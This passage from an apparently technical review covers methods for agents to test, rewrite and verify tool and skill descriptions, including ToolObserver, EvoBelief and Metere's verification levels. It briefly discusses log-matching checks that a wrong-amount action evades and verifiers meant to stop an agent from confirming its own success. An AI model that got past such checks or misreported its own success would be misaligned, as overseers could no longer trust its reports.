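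Play2Prompt used 3.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens as ToolObserver on the function calls. It tested hundreds of functions, most of which the current task didn't need, while ToolObserver tried only the two to four that came with the task. The difference would probably shrink if many tasks used the same tools, because Play2Prompt would only have to test each tool once.

A better description of one tool can also make an agent's choices worse, even if the description is accurate. In a version of the chess test where the programs differed in strength, Play2Prompt described the second-best program well and the best one poorly. GPT-5 then almost always picked the second-best program, and the rate at which it picked the best one fell from about 25% to nearly zero.

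ToolObserver makes the agent repeat its tasks with working tools. This is harmless for weather reports, but without a sandbox, a payment agent could charge a customer in every round. The offline mode also needs correct answers, which a company may not have. The online mode depends on tools whose output shows errors. If an API ignores a misnamed filter and returns a plausible count, as many did in Dip and colleagues' tests, the editor may write that the filter works. Editing stops when the description stops changing, which can happen while the description is still false.

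Merging the drafts keeps only the rules that appear across batches, which removes many mistakes but may also remove true exceptions. If yen orders appeared in only one batch, the merged description could say "amounts are in cents" and leave out yen. The algorithm also doesn't recheck a finished description after the tool changes.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a similar design, in which an agent receives a flawed MCP tool, tries to use it and rewrites its description so that other agents can avoid the same failures. By testing the tool dozens of times, the agent found "key nuances and bugs". Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Anthropic doesn't report how many tools this figure covers or how often the rewritten descriptions were wrong, and finishing faster doesn't show that the results were correct.

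Anthropic also recommends testing rewritten tools on tasks that weren't used in the rewriting, since a description can fit the first set of tasks too closely. In one case, Claude kept adding "2025" to web searches, which biased the results, and Anthropic fixed this by improving the search tool's description. A fix that warned only against adding 2025 would have needed revising the next year.

### Rewriting without a test

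Testing every tool is slow, so Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a small model to improve tool descriptions without calling the tools. They first had an agent use 991 real tools and created better descriptions from its successes and failures. They then trained the small model to write these descriptions. Early in training, its input often included a summary of the agent's attempts to use the tool. Later, it was usually given only the original description and parameter list, which is all it gets for a new tool.

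One service that scores how walkable an address is had the description "Get Walk Score". Its format parameter had text copied from a film database, with the options "movie, series, episode". Because the trained model had seen hundreds of other tools, it inferred that latitude must lie between −90 and 90 and that the format should be "json" or empty.

Clearer descriptions helped most on tasks with several steps and many tools. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 49.5% to 74.9% on requests to a film database and from 34.9% to 49.3% on requests to Spotify. When the researchers added up to 150 unneeded tools to another benchmark, the new descriptions improved success by an average of 60.89% relative to the originals. On single-step tasks, success rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%, and an ordinary prompt with general writing guidelines did slightly better, at 61.6%.

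These results don't show that the method corrects false statements. Before testing, Guo and colleagues fixed some parameter lists that disagreed with what the servers required, which removed some of the errors that a test would have to detect. If a manual wrongly says "amount in dollars", the model might rewrite this as "a decimal amount in dollars, such as 50.00", which is clearer but just as wrong.

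The researchers acknowledge that the model may invent constraints, such as a range of values that the server doesn't enforce, and they haven't measured how often this happens. Ordinary use may never expose such an error. For example, an agent that reads about an invented $1,000 limit will split a $1,500 charge in two and never send the request that would disprove the limit.

Once the model is trained, the method costs almost nothing per tool, so the money saved could pay for tests. Each constraint in a rewritten description is specific enough to check. The Android system mentioned above adds a tool only after it passes its tests, and the same rule could apply to rewritten descriptions.

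### Rules that can lose their authority

ToolObserver and Guo and colleagues' model both produce ordinary text, which agents will trust until someone changes it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, store what an agent learns as rules that must pass tests before the agent can use them, and that can later lose this status. Each rule has the form

C and A ⇒ Y

meaning that if condition C holds and the agent does A, it should observe Y. For the payment service, C is "the order is in US dollars", A is "send amount=100", and Y is "the receipt shows $1.00".

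The system proposes a rule when a result contradicts its prediction or when an unanswered question affects the next decision. It may run an experiment only if at least two plausible outcomes would lead to different actions. Before the experiment, it decides which results would support the rule and which would contradict it. If the necessary condition didn't hold or the outcome was ambiguous, the test counts neither for nor against the rule.

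A new rule can't yet guide the agent's work. Before the agent can use it across tasks, at least two separate episodes involving at least two different sets of objects must support it. The event that suggested the rule doesn't count as support, and neither does a success that came from following it. If the $1.00 receipt suggested that the field is in cents, the agent would need other evidence to validate that rule.

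When a rule fails, EvoBelief first narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. For example, if a rule about cents worked for dollars and euros but failed for yen, it would stop applying to yen. A rule that no longer has enough support loses its authority, but EvoBelief keeps a record of it so that new evidence can restore it. EvoBelief permanently retires a rule that has failed repeatedly and has no remaining support.

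Wang and colleagues found that adding EvoBelief's learned rules to a basic agent raised its success rate on 134 simulated household tasks from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. Haiku's gain was only 11 points when the agents could also look up what had happened in earlier tasks, because those memories supplied some of the same information as the rules.

A test with locked doors is closer to the problem of stale documents. Each series had 40 episodes, and the key that opened the door changed without warning after episode 20. The table shows the success rates with Haiku in two versions of the test, both of which also had other hidden rules.

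| Version and agent | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty, no learned rules | 0% | 0% |
| Same version, EvoBelief | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push, no learned rules | 1.7% | 0% |
| Same version, EvoBelief | 78.3% | 81.7% |

EvoBelief used part of its early episodes for experiments, which explains why its success could be higher after the change. When the old key stopped working, the system retired the rule, experimented again and validated a new one. Without the experiments, the important rules never gained enough support, and success stayed at the level of the agent without rules.

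The experiments use steps and model calls. In the locked-door test, the system made about 8.5 model calls per decision. In a simulated laboratory where agents had to discover a physical law, EvoBelief could spend up to 208 of its 320 actions on experiments. It completed 10 of 12 normal tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other agents completed none.

The design also requires a lot of custom code in each environment to turn observations into rules, count the evidence and decide when a rule applies. The results therefore don't show that a model would follow this procedure if a prompt merely described it.

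A wrong rule could still pass the tests. EvoBelief requires tests across different episodes and objects, but it doesn't require tests that would fail for different reasons. A sandbox with a permanent fault would support the same wrong rule in every episode, and the rule would gain authority. The system also can't retire a rule unless it sees the rule fail. The failure is obvious when a key doesn't open a door, but not when a wrong charge is followed by "success".

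All of these experiments took place in simulations where a failed test did no lasting damage. For costly or irreversible tests in real settings, Wang and colleagues propose explicit risk limits or human approval.

### Labels that record who has checked what

An agent can avoid repeating a test if it can see that someone has already run it. Metere proposes labeling skills for this purpose. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Each skill lists the kinds of action it may take, such as writing to a folder or making a payment, and has one of four verification levels.

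| Level | What someone has checked | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Each one needs approval |
| Declared | An authorized reviewer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its list | Listed actions need no approval from a person |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents set up to be destructive | As for declared, but the software stops the session if its log doesn't match the observed changes |
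| Formal | A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list | As for tested |

New skills start as unverified. A valid signature doesn't raise a skill's verification level, because it shows who endorsed the skill, not whether it behaves as described. Only the operator, or someone the operator authorizes, can raise the level, and only before a session begins. The agent can't change a loaded skill without approval, and any edit voids the earlier test.

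Metere argues that people who must approve every irreversible action will soon approve everything without reading it. Checking a skill once lets them concentrate on unverified skills. But this depends heavily on the reviewer, since a single reading is enough to remove the approval step for every listed action.

The tested level requires every change in the world to match an approved action in the log, and every approved action to match a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check caught every fault that Metere inserted and raised no false alarms, but each inserted fault created exactly the kind of mismatch that the check looks for. The check compares the type of action and its target but not the content, a limit that Metere acknowledges. If an agent charges the right customer $5,000 instead of $50, the check finds no mismatch. A skill could therefore have the tested label and still repeat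 the manual's mistake about dollars.

A formal proof would leave the same gap. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes ways to produce the proofs that Metere's highest level requires, but these proofs would show only that a skill stays within its listed capabilities. A skill allowed to make payments could have such a proof and still charge the wrong amount.

Others propose labels that cover more than containment. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes attaching testable criteria to each skill and having a separate verifier report whether the skill met them. For a payment skill, the criterion could be that a $50 order produces a $50 receipt. Using a separate verifier makes it harder for an agent to confirm its own success, but people have to trust the verifier and its tests. If the test's author took the expected receipt from the old manual, the verifier would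 reject the correct skill.

Labels can also go out of date. Metere ties each test to the exact text of the skill, so an edit voids the label but a change in the payment service doesn't. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes a revocable credential that also names the model and agent software used in the test and includes records that others can recheck, but its listed fields don't include the version of any outside service. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses trust scores that can decay and converts them into four levels. Decay would eventually prompt a new check of a neglected skill, but it would also downgrade skills that are still correct, and it could be too slow to catch a service that changes the day after a test.

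The payment agent could deal with this by storing its test alongside the correction. It would send amount=100 to the sandbox again whenever the service reports a new version, and at the start of each day in case a new version goes unreported. If the receipt no longer shows $1.00, the agent should mark the line as unverified and ask again before it charges anyone.
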